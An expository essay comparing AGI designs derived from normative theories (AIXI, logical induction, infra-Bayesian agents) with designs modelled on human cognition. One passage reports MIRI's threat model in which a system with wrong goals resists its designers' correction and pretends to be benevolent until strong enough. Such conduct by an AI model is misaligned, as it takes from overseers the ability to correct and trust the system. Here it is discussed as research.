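# Should the First AGI Be Designed from Normative Principles or Modelled on Human Cognition?

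## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Its builders could start from explicit principles for how an agent ought to reason and decide, or from findings in psychology and neuroscience about how people think. Researchers have argued since the early 2000s about which starting point to use for the first AGI. They disagree partly about feasibility, since one route may be easier to finish, and partly about safety.

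Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels, according to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu. The disagreement matters when someone claims that AGI has been achieved. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. People can also disagree about what counts as part of the system. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from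 one request to the next.

These definitions don't specify how the system works inside. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, editors of the collection *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), preferred that term to "human-level intelligence" partly because the systems in their book did not necessarily imitate the brain. AGI researcher Pei Wang observes in a web introduction, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, that an AGI project typically has a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a formal model of that theory, and a program that runs the model. The question here is whether the theory should come from normative principles or from human cognition.

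A normative theory states how an agent ought to form beliefs and make choices. The standard examples are probability theory for beliefs and expected utility theory for choices. A descriptive theory states how an actual agent, usually a human, forms beliefs and makes choices, mistakes included. An AI design is normative if its builders derive its main parts from a stated normative theory, or show that those parts approximate one. It is cognitively inspired if they copy or adapt its main parts from a theory of human cognition or the brain.

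### One medical test, two kinds of answer

Suppose 1% of a population has a disease. A test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 9% of the people who do not. A woman tests positive. How likely is she to have the disease?

Bayes' rule, the part of probability theory that governs how evidence should change a belief, settles the matter. Take the probability that she is ill and tests positive, and divide it by the probability that she tests positive at all:

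P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

The same calculation is easier with counts of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 89 also test positive. That makes about 98 positive results, of which 9 are correct. The healthy group is so much larger that even a small error rate produces more false positives than true ones.

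In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) reports giving this problem, with breast cancer as the disease, to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent put the chance at 80% to 90%, and another 19% put it at 1%.

A normative design would output 9.2%, while a faithful model of those gynaecologists would output between 80% and 90% most of the time, 1% about one time in five, and other figures the rest of the time. Averaging these outputs into a single answer would misrepresent nearly all of the gynaecologists.

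The wording of a problem can also change how people's answers are distributed. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave people two problems with the same numbers and the same correct answer, 57%. In the first, a computer picked urn A with probability 25% and otherwise urn B, then drew a green ball. Green balls made up 80% of A and 20% of B, and people estimated the probability that the ball came from A. In the second, 25% of a city's taxis were green, a witness who identified colours correctly 80% of the time reported a green taxi at an accident, and people estimated the probability that the taxi was green. Answers to the urn problem clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. In the taxi problem, many more people answered around 80%, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. Few people in either version combined the two numbers. A normative design would answer 57% to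 both problems if it extracted the same statistics from them, whereas a faithful human model would have to reproduce the shift in answers.

Doctors estimate the chance of disease more accurately when they see counts of people instead of probabilities. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, found that physicians were correct in 10% of cases with probabilities and 46% with counts. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, found a similar effect outside medicine. They gave 577 medical students problems about mushrooms and choir members, and 36% of answers were correct with probabilities and 68% with counts. An hour's training raised the score on the probability version to 64%. Gigerenzer argues that counts are easier because people met information in that form long before anyone invented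 probability theory. If so, the gynaecologists' errors were partly a product of an unnatural format. But Bordalo and colleagues found that when the question left out the alternative hypothesis, many people ignored it even with counts in front of them. Anyone who proposes to model human judgement therefore has to specify which judgement, in what format and after how much training.

The example is unfair to both sides. It gives the normative design all three numbers and a complete list of hypotheses, which are seldom available in practice. Few people who favour a cognitively inspired design want to reproduce the gynaecologists' mistakes. They want the mechanisms that let a person see, remember, learn and plan with limited time and knowledge, and may hope to have them without the errors. Reproducing human answers is also different from reproducing human thinking. Centaur, a neural network that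 Binz and colleagues tuned on more than 10 million responses from about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, predicted people's behaviour better than models built for the individual tasks. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) argues that this leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. On that view, Centaur would not count as a cognitively inspired design, however well it predicted a gynaecologist's answers.

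### Rational norms and moral norms

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. To extend the example from belief to action, suppose that immediate surgery is worth 10 units to a woman who has the disease and −2 units to a woman who does not, while waiting for a second test is worth 0 to both. At a 9.2% chance of disease, surgery has an expected utility of 0.092 × 10 − 0.908 × 2, or about −0.9, so under expected utility theory the doctor should wait. A doctor who believes that the chance is 85% would get 8.2 from the same formula and operate.

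If needless surgery lowers utility by 0.5 units instead of 2, the expected utility at 9.2% becomes about +0.5, and the recommendation flips although no belief has changed. Neither probability theory nor expected utility theory determines which figure is right. Norms of rationality govern how an agent should form beliefs from evidence and make choices from its beliefs and values. Moral norms concern which values it ought to have and what it may do to others. "Normative design" refers only to norms of rationality, so a system designed this way could pursue terrible ends with perfect consistency. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) made this point about an optimiser, a process that steers the future towards some outcome, which would steer the future anywhere given a suitable utility function.

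Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes the failure that worries people most, an extremely powerful agent "with values misaligned with humanity's interests". Neither kind of design rules out this failure by definition. Somebody must supply the values in a normative design separately, and a close copy of human motivation would include human vices as well as human sympathies.

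### Why the first one matters

The debate is about the first AGI because some participants expect no second attempt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute, explains the reasoning in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that an AI able to improve AI could set off a cascade of improvements. MIRI concedes that improvements get harder as the easy ones run out, but still thinks that the first AI with humanlike skill at AI research might far exceed human ability before researchers and policy-makers could prepare adequate safety measures. It compares human beings to the first molecule that copied itself, which was crude but important because it came first, and suggests that the first self-improving AIs may have a similarly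 strong influence on what follows them.

A wrong goal might also be difficult to correct. MIRI argues that if someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not now want people to die. The institute uses this example to show how a system could keep good goals as it rewrites itself, but the same reasoning applies to bad goals. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and MIRI adds that it might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough not to need to.

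Some people reject this premise. Tim Tyler, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), thought it more sensible to expect a range of more and less desirable outcomes than a test that humanity either passes or fails. According to 吴, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point even afterwards. If Karpathy is right, there may be no distinct "first" system to argue about, and designers will have many chances to notice and repair mistakes. The case for settling the design in advance is then much weaker, but it still has some force because early systems could influence later ones by helping to build them. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) calls for caution with systems that help in this way as well as with systems that themselves exceed human intelligence.

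The requirement to be first also creates a difficulty for anyone who favours the safest design. In the same 2008 comment thread, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race. Legg also expected safety research without a concrete AGI design to miss important things. Yudkowsky replied that safety was not a module to add to a finished AI, and that work on a safe AGI was AGI research with the unstable solutions crossed out. This answers Legg's point about needing a concrete design better than his point about speed. A safe design that arrives second cannot be the first AGI, so feasibility and safety have to be weighed together.

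### How the question arose

Yudkowsky has taken both sides of this question. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's collection, took the human mind as its guide. It described intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts, arranged in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple process that explains everything. But the chapter called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template" and did not recommend copying the brain. Yudkowsky thought engineers would probably tidy up what evolution had produced, but should do so nervously, in case they left out something important.

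A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether this was still too close to the human pattern. Yudkowsky answered that people could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it while building it. *My Naturalistic Awakening* dismisses that answer as an excuse, comparing it to the belief, among people who do not understand flight, that a flying machine needs feathers. By then Yudkowsky had come to see human intelligence and natural selection as two cases of a more general kind of process, one that squeezes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. A textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes also changed his views. As Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Jaynes presented probability theory as a set of laws that bind every reasoner, so that even an unavoidable approximation to them loses something. Yudkowsky abandoned his old theories and took up probability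 and decision theory.

In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, Yudkowsky holds that an AI should look nothing like a human brain, but he does not regret studying neuroanatomy, which taught him that minds divide into parts like the visual cortex, not parts like a "commonsense reasoning module". Roko, a commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, objected that we shouldn't build a utility maximiser just because it is easy to describe mathematically, and that human values might not fit the formalism.

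Others had started from mathematics all along. Goertzel and Pennachin's collection also included work by Marcus Hutter. His AIXI, a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent, is part of what Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls the first mathematical theory of general AI. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), in a copy that a blogger posted that April, praised the work of Hutter and others but admitted that it had "not yet been connected with pragmatic AGI designs", and made that connection a major goal. The institute also judged Bayesian techniques too slow for a practical AGI on the computers of the time and called for approximations. Its programme included both approaches, with plans for a decision theory of self-modifying systems and for a developmental psychology of "baby AGIs" that drew on Piaget's work on children. Between 2010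 and 2012, people at the institute argued over these matters with Goertzel and Wang, who were building their own AGI systems.

Both camps assumed that someone would write down how the machine should reason. The strongest AI systems today are instead trained systems, whose way of reasoning emerges as developers optimise a neural network on data or reward.

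## Designs derived from normative principles

To derive a machine's parts from a normative theory, its builders need an explicit standard, precise enough to check whether an agent meets it. Nobody has found a general standard that a real computer can fully meet, so the builders must also explain what the machine loses by approximating it. A program that multiplies a few probabilities among many hand-tuned rules does not qualify, because nobody can say which standard the whole program approximates or how closely.

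AIXI is the most fully worked-out example. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the problem of AI had never been properly defined. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a program that drives a car, because nobody has stated mathematically what driving a car requires. Hutter offered AIXI as a definition of the whole problem and treated how much computation it requires as a separate matter.

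### AIXI step by step

In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. If it knew how likely each observation and reward was after each action, it could use expected utility theory to choose its actions. It usually does not know these probabilities, so Hutter's AIXI replaces them with a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could simulate. Ray Solomonoff had already used such a mixture to predict sequences of data, and AIXI extends it to an agent that acts.

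Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's action at step t as follows, where the brackets after each "max" or Σ show what it ranges over:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter q stands for a program that represents a possible environment, taking in the agent's actions and putting out observations (o) and rewards (r). U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum covers the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then continue with one particular future. Each program is weighted by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards in that future, from now until m steps ahead. The alternating "max"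 and Σ signs mean that the agent assumes it will take the best action at each later step, and averages over the environment's possible replies. "Arg max" means the action with the highest result.

The weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) are called the universal prior. Each weight is the chance of producing the program q by tossing a fair coin for each of its ℓ(q) bits. A particular 10-bit program would come up on average once in 1,024 attempts, and each extra bit halves the chance. Simple environments therefore start with more weight than complicated ones, but every computable environment starts with some.

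Suppose that only two programs fit what an agent has seen, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can pull lever A, which gives a reward of 1 under the short program and 0 under the long one, or lever B, which gives 0.5 under both. With one round to play, A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, against 0.5 for B, so the agent pulls A. If A gives no reward, the short program predicted wrongly and is ruled out. The long program then has all the weight and A's expected reward falls to 0, so the agent would pull B if there were another round.

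The formula also determines when to experiment, without a separate rule for exploration. Swapping the two lengths gives the program under which A pays a weight of only 0.2. With one round left, the agent pulls B, because A's expected reward is 0.2 and B's is 0.5. With ten rounds left, it tries A first. There is a 20% chance that A pays and the agent earns 10 in total, and an 80% chance that it wastes one round and then earns 4.5 from B. The expected total is 5.6, compared with 5 from pulling B throughout.

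The derivation also provides a guarantee about learning. Veness and colleagues show that if the shortest program for the true environment is K bits long, the agent's total expected squared prediction error over its lifetime is at most K × ln 2. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 693 however long the agent lives, so its errors must eventually become tiny or very rare. This bound covers only predictions about the actions the agent takes, so the agent may remain wrong indefinitely about actions it never takes.

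### Why AIXI cannot be built

AIXI is incomputable. To calculate the weights, a computer would have to determine which programs reproduce the agent's history. Some programs run forever without producing the next symbol, and no general procedure can distinguish all of these from programs that are merely slow. A computer could improve its approximation of the weights as it ran, but it could never determine how accurate the approximation was.

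Hutter's remedy, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most time t per cycle, and chooses the one for which it can prove the highest reward. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any other agent within the same limits. Its computing time per cycle is on the order of t × 2^l, which is about 10^30 times t for programs of just 100 bits.

AIXI also stands outside its world. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that pass symbols to each other on shared tapes, and each also has a tape that the other cannot reach. Nothing in the environment can read the agent's program, damage it or switch it off. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating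 them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such a player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant think they understand how Alexei works but find Emmy confusing.

Like Emmy, a real computer is smaller than the world it has to model, and that world contains the computer itself. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments that a program can simulate. No program can simulate AIXI, so none of these environments contains AIXI.

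Veness and colleagues treat AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour for an agent with unlimited computing power. They compare it to principles in statistics that guide the design of practical algorithms without being algorithms themselves.

### What the Monte Carlo approximation achieved

Veness and colleagues set out to show that a working agent could be derived from the AIXI formula by replacing its two computationally demanding parts with methods that need less computation. For learning, they replaced the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees. Such a tree is in effect a table that gives the probability of the next bit from the preceding bits, up to 96 of them in these experiments. Simpler trees get more weight, as in the universal prior, and an existing algorithm called context tree weighting averages over all the trees efficiently. For planning, the agent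 samples possible futures at random and examines the promising ones more closely. In the largest test, a full calculation four steps ahead would have covered up to about 2 × 10^31 combinations of actions, observations and rewards, whereas the agent sampled 500 futures per move.

They tested it on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the wrong door and gains 10 for finding the gold. It can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. Other tests included mazes, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and a poker game with three cards. The agent came close to optimal play on all eight problems for which the optimum was known, and it did at least as well as two rival learning algorithms. It needed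 a lot of experience to do so, with 25,000 cycles for the tiger problem and five million for the poker.

The ninth problem was a version of the video game Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth catching.

The agent built by Veness and colleagues is guaranteed to predict well only if some suffix tree of limited depth predicts well, which is a weaker guarantee than AIXI's. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. AIXI's automatic balance between experiment and reward took too much computation, so they replaced it with a rule they chose themselves rather than derived from the AIXI formula. Under this rule, the agent acts at random much of the time at first and less often as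 it gains experience.

### The prior can decide everything

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which for AIXI is determined by the choice of universal Turing machine U. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

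The two-lever example shows why if we add a third program, under which B gives 0.5 as before but a single pull of A ends all reward forever. We can choose a machine on which this program is so short that it gets a weight of 0.9, leaving 0.08 and 0.02 for the original two. With ten rounds to play, the expected total reward is now about 0.9 for trying A first and 5 for pulling B throughout, so the agent pulls B. B gives 0.5, as all three programs predicted, so the weights don't change. The agent therefore never pulls A and never finds out that it was safe.

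Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They prove that for any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program could carry out, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some tiny amount. AIXI does so because, under this prior, it assigns a high probability to losing everything if it deviates. The prior still meets every formal requirement, since it gives some weight to every computable environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy, computable or not, there is a universal prior under which AIXI would follow it.

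The result also undermines the claims that AIXI is optimal. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a bad prior can score close to the minimum on a test that uses a different prior, and on some tests doing nothing scores close to the maximum. AIXI does meet a weaker standard, which is that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard, because for any policy one can invent an environment that rewards it and punishes any other.

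Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural" to guide a designer who wants to avoid them. One could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine, but the designer would still have to choose the reference machine. The requirement would also fail to exclude dogma about simple policies, since the translator need be only slightly longer than a description of the policy.

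Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. The agent BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum whatever its prior. To do so, it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the formal criterion by walking into a trap it cannot escape, because every policy is then equally good. An optimality theorem of this kind therefore gives little assurance that the first AGI would be safe.

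The later result shows that an AIXI always has some bias, which its designer supplies by choosing U, although Hutter had described AIXI in 2003 as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Probability theory specifies how the weights should change with evidence, but it constrains their starting values much less.

### Norms for machines with limited resources

Ordinary probability theory requires an agent that is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. No real machine can meet this requirement, even if it never acts. For example, when asked whether a particular 300-digit number is prime, the agent must assign a probability of either 100% or 0%, but a real machine might need to answer before it has finished the calculation.

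Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) proposes a standard for such cases and explains it with an imaginary market. For each mathematical statement, traders can buy and sell a share that will be worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Each day the agent sets the price of every share, and that price is its degree of belief in the statement. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of the axioms. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can exploit the market.

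This requirement means that a logical inductor's belief in each statement must eventually settle down. If the statement's price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy at the low price and sell at the high one, making at least 0.2 each time, forever, which the requirement rules out. Many other desirable properties can be proved in the same way, by describing a trader who would profit if the property failed.

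Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor is computable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, states that one exists for every theorem prover of this kind and calls the result a partial solution. It is partial in at least two ways. First, a computable procedure can still be far too slow to use. Second, because exploitation requires unlimited winnings, the standard permits any finite run of foolish prices, so it does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs will be reasonable by the time someone needs an answer.

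Bounded optimality deals with limited resources more directly, by looking for the best program that a particular machine can run in a particular kind of environment, rather than the best action. Suppose one program finds an action worth 10 in eight seconds, another finds an action worth 7 in one second, and each second of delay reduces the value by 1. The slow program scores 2 and the quick one scores 6, so the quick program is optimal for this machine. On a machine eight times as fast, the slow program scores 9 and the quick one just under 7, so the slow program is optimal. The agent doesn't have to calculate whether further thought is worth the time in either case, because the designer has already taken that into account in choosing the program.

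Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) claims that bounded optimality is desirable in practice, that people can construct programs that provably have it, and that AI can usefully be described as the study of it. They considered the first claim hardly controversial and admitted that the third might not last. Most of the paper defends the second by describing a class of agents for which one can find the optimal program efficiently. They also define a weaker version, asymptotic bounded optimality, which requires only that a program match the best one on sufficiently hard problems when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor.

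Of the standards discussed so far, this is the only one that a real machine could meet exactly. But the designer must search an enormous space of programs and know which environments the machine will face. Nobody has done this for anything like the range of tasks an AGI would have to handle. NARS, Pei Wang's cognitively inspired system, also starts from limits on time and knowledge, so concern for scarce resources does not by itself show whether a design is derived from normative principles or modelled on human cognition.

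### Agents that are part of their world

Much of the recent theory tries to model the agent as part of its environment. The simplest approach is to treat the agent's actions like its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to its whole history of actions and observations, as if one program had produced both. They found no detailed earlier analysis of this approach, though people had often assumed it would fail.

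Wyeth and Hutter prove that there is a sequence of actions after which joint AIXI never reliably learns even the rule that its reward is 1 when it outputs 1 and 0 when it outputs 0. This happens because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities in the universal mixture add up to less than 1. If one rescales them to add up to 1, the agent's predictions become correct in every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is not known whether this also holds in environments with an element of chance.

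The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses a sequence of actions that no program could generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would behave well in practice.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares two interpretations of the missing probability, and the choice between them can affect how an agent values its own survival. Suppose a mixture gives a 50% chance to a reward of +1 and a 30% chance to a reward of −1, and the remaining 20% is missing. One can read the 20% as the chance that the agent's history ends there. If an ending counts as 0, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. One can also read it as ignorance, so that the chance of −1 might be anything from 30% to 50%. A cautious agent that assumes the worst would then expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.5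 = 0.

A harder problem arises when the environment contains other agents that are also modelling the agent. If two players each have a list of strategies the other might use, each will work out the best response to that list. But this response may not be on the other player's list. If both players add the missing strategies, their beliefs change and so do their best responses, so the new lists may be incomplete again. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because Bayesian learning is only guaranteed to work if the learner gives the truth some positive probability from the start.

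*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the grain of truth problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer false. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random with suitable odds.

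With this device they construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to the class itself. They prove that Bayesian players who draw their beliefs from this class and repeatedly play a known game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players do not know the game either, the same holds for agents that repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act as though it were true.

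A computer can approximate all this ever more closely, although it can't compute how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter see that as a real improvement on AIXI and think people underrate the approach. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. Such an agent has no need to make itself more efficient, so the theory largely leaves out self-improvement, the process that makes the first AGI seem important.

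*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further in treating the agent as part of the world. Most of the team works at Google, and Hutter is again a member. The paper's agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. What an agent learns about itself is then evidence about other agents that resemble it.

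Treating an agent as embedded, or part of the environment it reasons about, changes what counts as rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice in classical game theory. Now suppose the other player is a copy of the agent, and let p be the probability that the two make the same choice. The expected score is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for defecting, so cooperation is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an embedded agent should reason this way, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice.

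Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to behaviour in which each one responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are. These beliefs might be mistaken about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and the agents respond to the similarities that really exist only under further conditions. The proof assumes that each agent's hypotheses include the true universe. To show that this assumption can be met, they construct an idealised predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can reason consistently about universes that contain agents using the same predictor. They also show that the universal prior favours universes with similar agents, because describing two similar agents takes a shorter program than describing two unrelated ones. A critic could accept every theorem and still object that they have assumed the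 disputed decision theory instead of deriving it.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, instead gives up the assumption that the agent has the true world among its hypotheses. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory made for cases where this assumption fails. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that any set of hypotheses containing an exact description of the physical world would be far too large for an agent to handle, because the world is so much more complex than the agent.

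Their hypotheses are deliberately incomplete. Each one specifies a set of probability distributions without specifying which one applies. A household robot could predict quite precisely how a cup will move when pushed, but predict only that the behaviour of the people in the house will stay within certain limits. The agent judges each action by its worst case within the set. If lever A pays somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9 on average, and lever B pays 0.5, the agent prefers B. A Bayesian who considered every value in that range equally likely would expect 0.6 from A and choose it.

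Appel and Kosoy measure success by regret. An agent that knew the right hypothesis could guarantee itself a certain reward per round, and regret is the total amount by which the learner falls short of that guarantee. For one important family of problems, they prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Quadrupling the rounds therefore only about doubles the total regret, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. The benchmark is modest because it is the reward an agent could guarantee in the worst case, not the best reward it could have achieved. The result also requires at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, though that hypothesis can be incomplete, and the algorithm is too slow for any but small problems.

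*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) made the first progress on speed. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options like the levers above. The paper describes a learner with the same square-root growth in regret whose running time is polynomial, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A simpler learner in the same paper illustrates the idea. It keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible, chooses the option with the best worst case inside that region, and plays it many times. If the average result falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it.

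The fast learner works only if the rewards and constraints on outcomes are linear, the options and outcomes form round balls, and the constraints satisfy a further geometric condition. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small relaxations of these conditions make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner exists for them unless P = NP. They call their result a small step and say it lies on the boundary of what is tractable.

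Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents have only just begun. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an implementation for problems with two levers, which are far simpler than Pacman, let alone the tasks an AGI would face. When the researchers gave their agent the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent, and no sets of probability distributions to be cautious about, the two agents made identical choices in all four test environments. The theory predicts this, so the result suggests that the code is correct.

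Infra-Bayesian hypotheses do not by themselves put the agent inside the world. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel attempt to do this by letting each hypothesis cover both the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations a given universe is running, and the agent can look for itself among them. However, such an agent cannot prefer that a computation not be run. If suffering is a kind of computation, the agent could not want less of it, although most people do. Kosoy has called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) concerns a version without this restriction.

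## Designs modelled on human cognition

People who model an AGI on human cognition start with a mind that already works, rather than with a standard of good reasoning that a machine would have to meet, as in the previous section. They have to decide how much of the human mind to copy, and nobody knows in advance which of its features, such as neurons, moods and forgetfulness, a thinking machine needs.

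Wang observes in *Artificial General Intelligence* that every AGI project takes inspiration from human intelligence but describes it at its own level of abstraction. Some projects try to reproduce the structure of the brain, others a set of mental functions, and others only the principles behind them. Wang adds that the best way to achieve one of these aims usually works poorly for the others.

### From a copied brain to a borrowed idea

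Whole brain emulation is the design closest to human cognition. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes scanning a particular person's brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. The result should think much as that person does. Eth expects emulation to require nanometre-scale probes, because much of the brain's processing happens inside its cells. An emulation's speed would depend on the hardware chosen to run it. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Eth cites, estimated that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times as fast as people.

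The builders of an emulation would need to know the brain in great detail, but they might not need to know how those details produce thought. Emulation therefore fits the definition of a cognitively inspired design awkwardly, because it copies a brain and may not rely on any theory of cognition.

Designers of neuromorphic AGI adopt certain key features of the brain's architecture without copying anyone's brain, so they need less detail about the brain and more understanding of how it works. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, uses "brain-like AGI" to mean this kind of system. Wang's examples of projects at this level include Hierarchical Temporal Memory, whose developers model a layer of cells in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. The designers can leave out whatever they consider inessential, which could include most of what makes a person kind or cruel.

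A cognitive architecture copies the organisation of the mind at a level above the neurons. Its designers specify a fixed set of memory systems and processes that all tasks share, and the knowledge for each task is programmed or learned. They are betting that the mind is regular enough at this level for them to build a working copy without modelling the neurons. The boundary with neuromorphic AGI isn't sharp. In *SAL*, Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues (2008) joined ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, to Leabra, a model built from simulated neural networks. They found the two surprisingly compatible given their very different origins.

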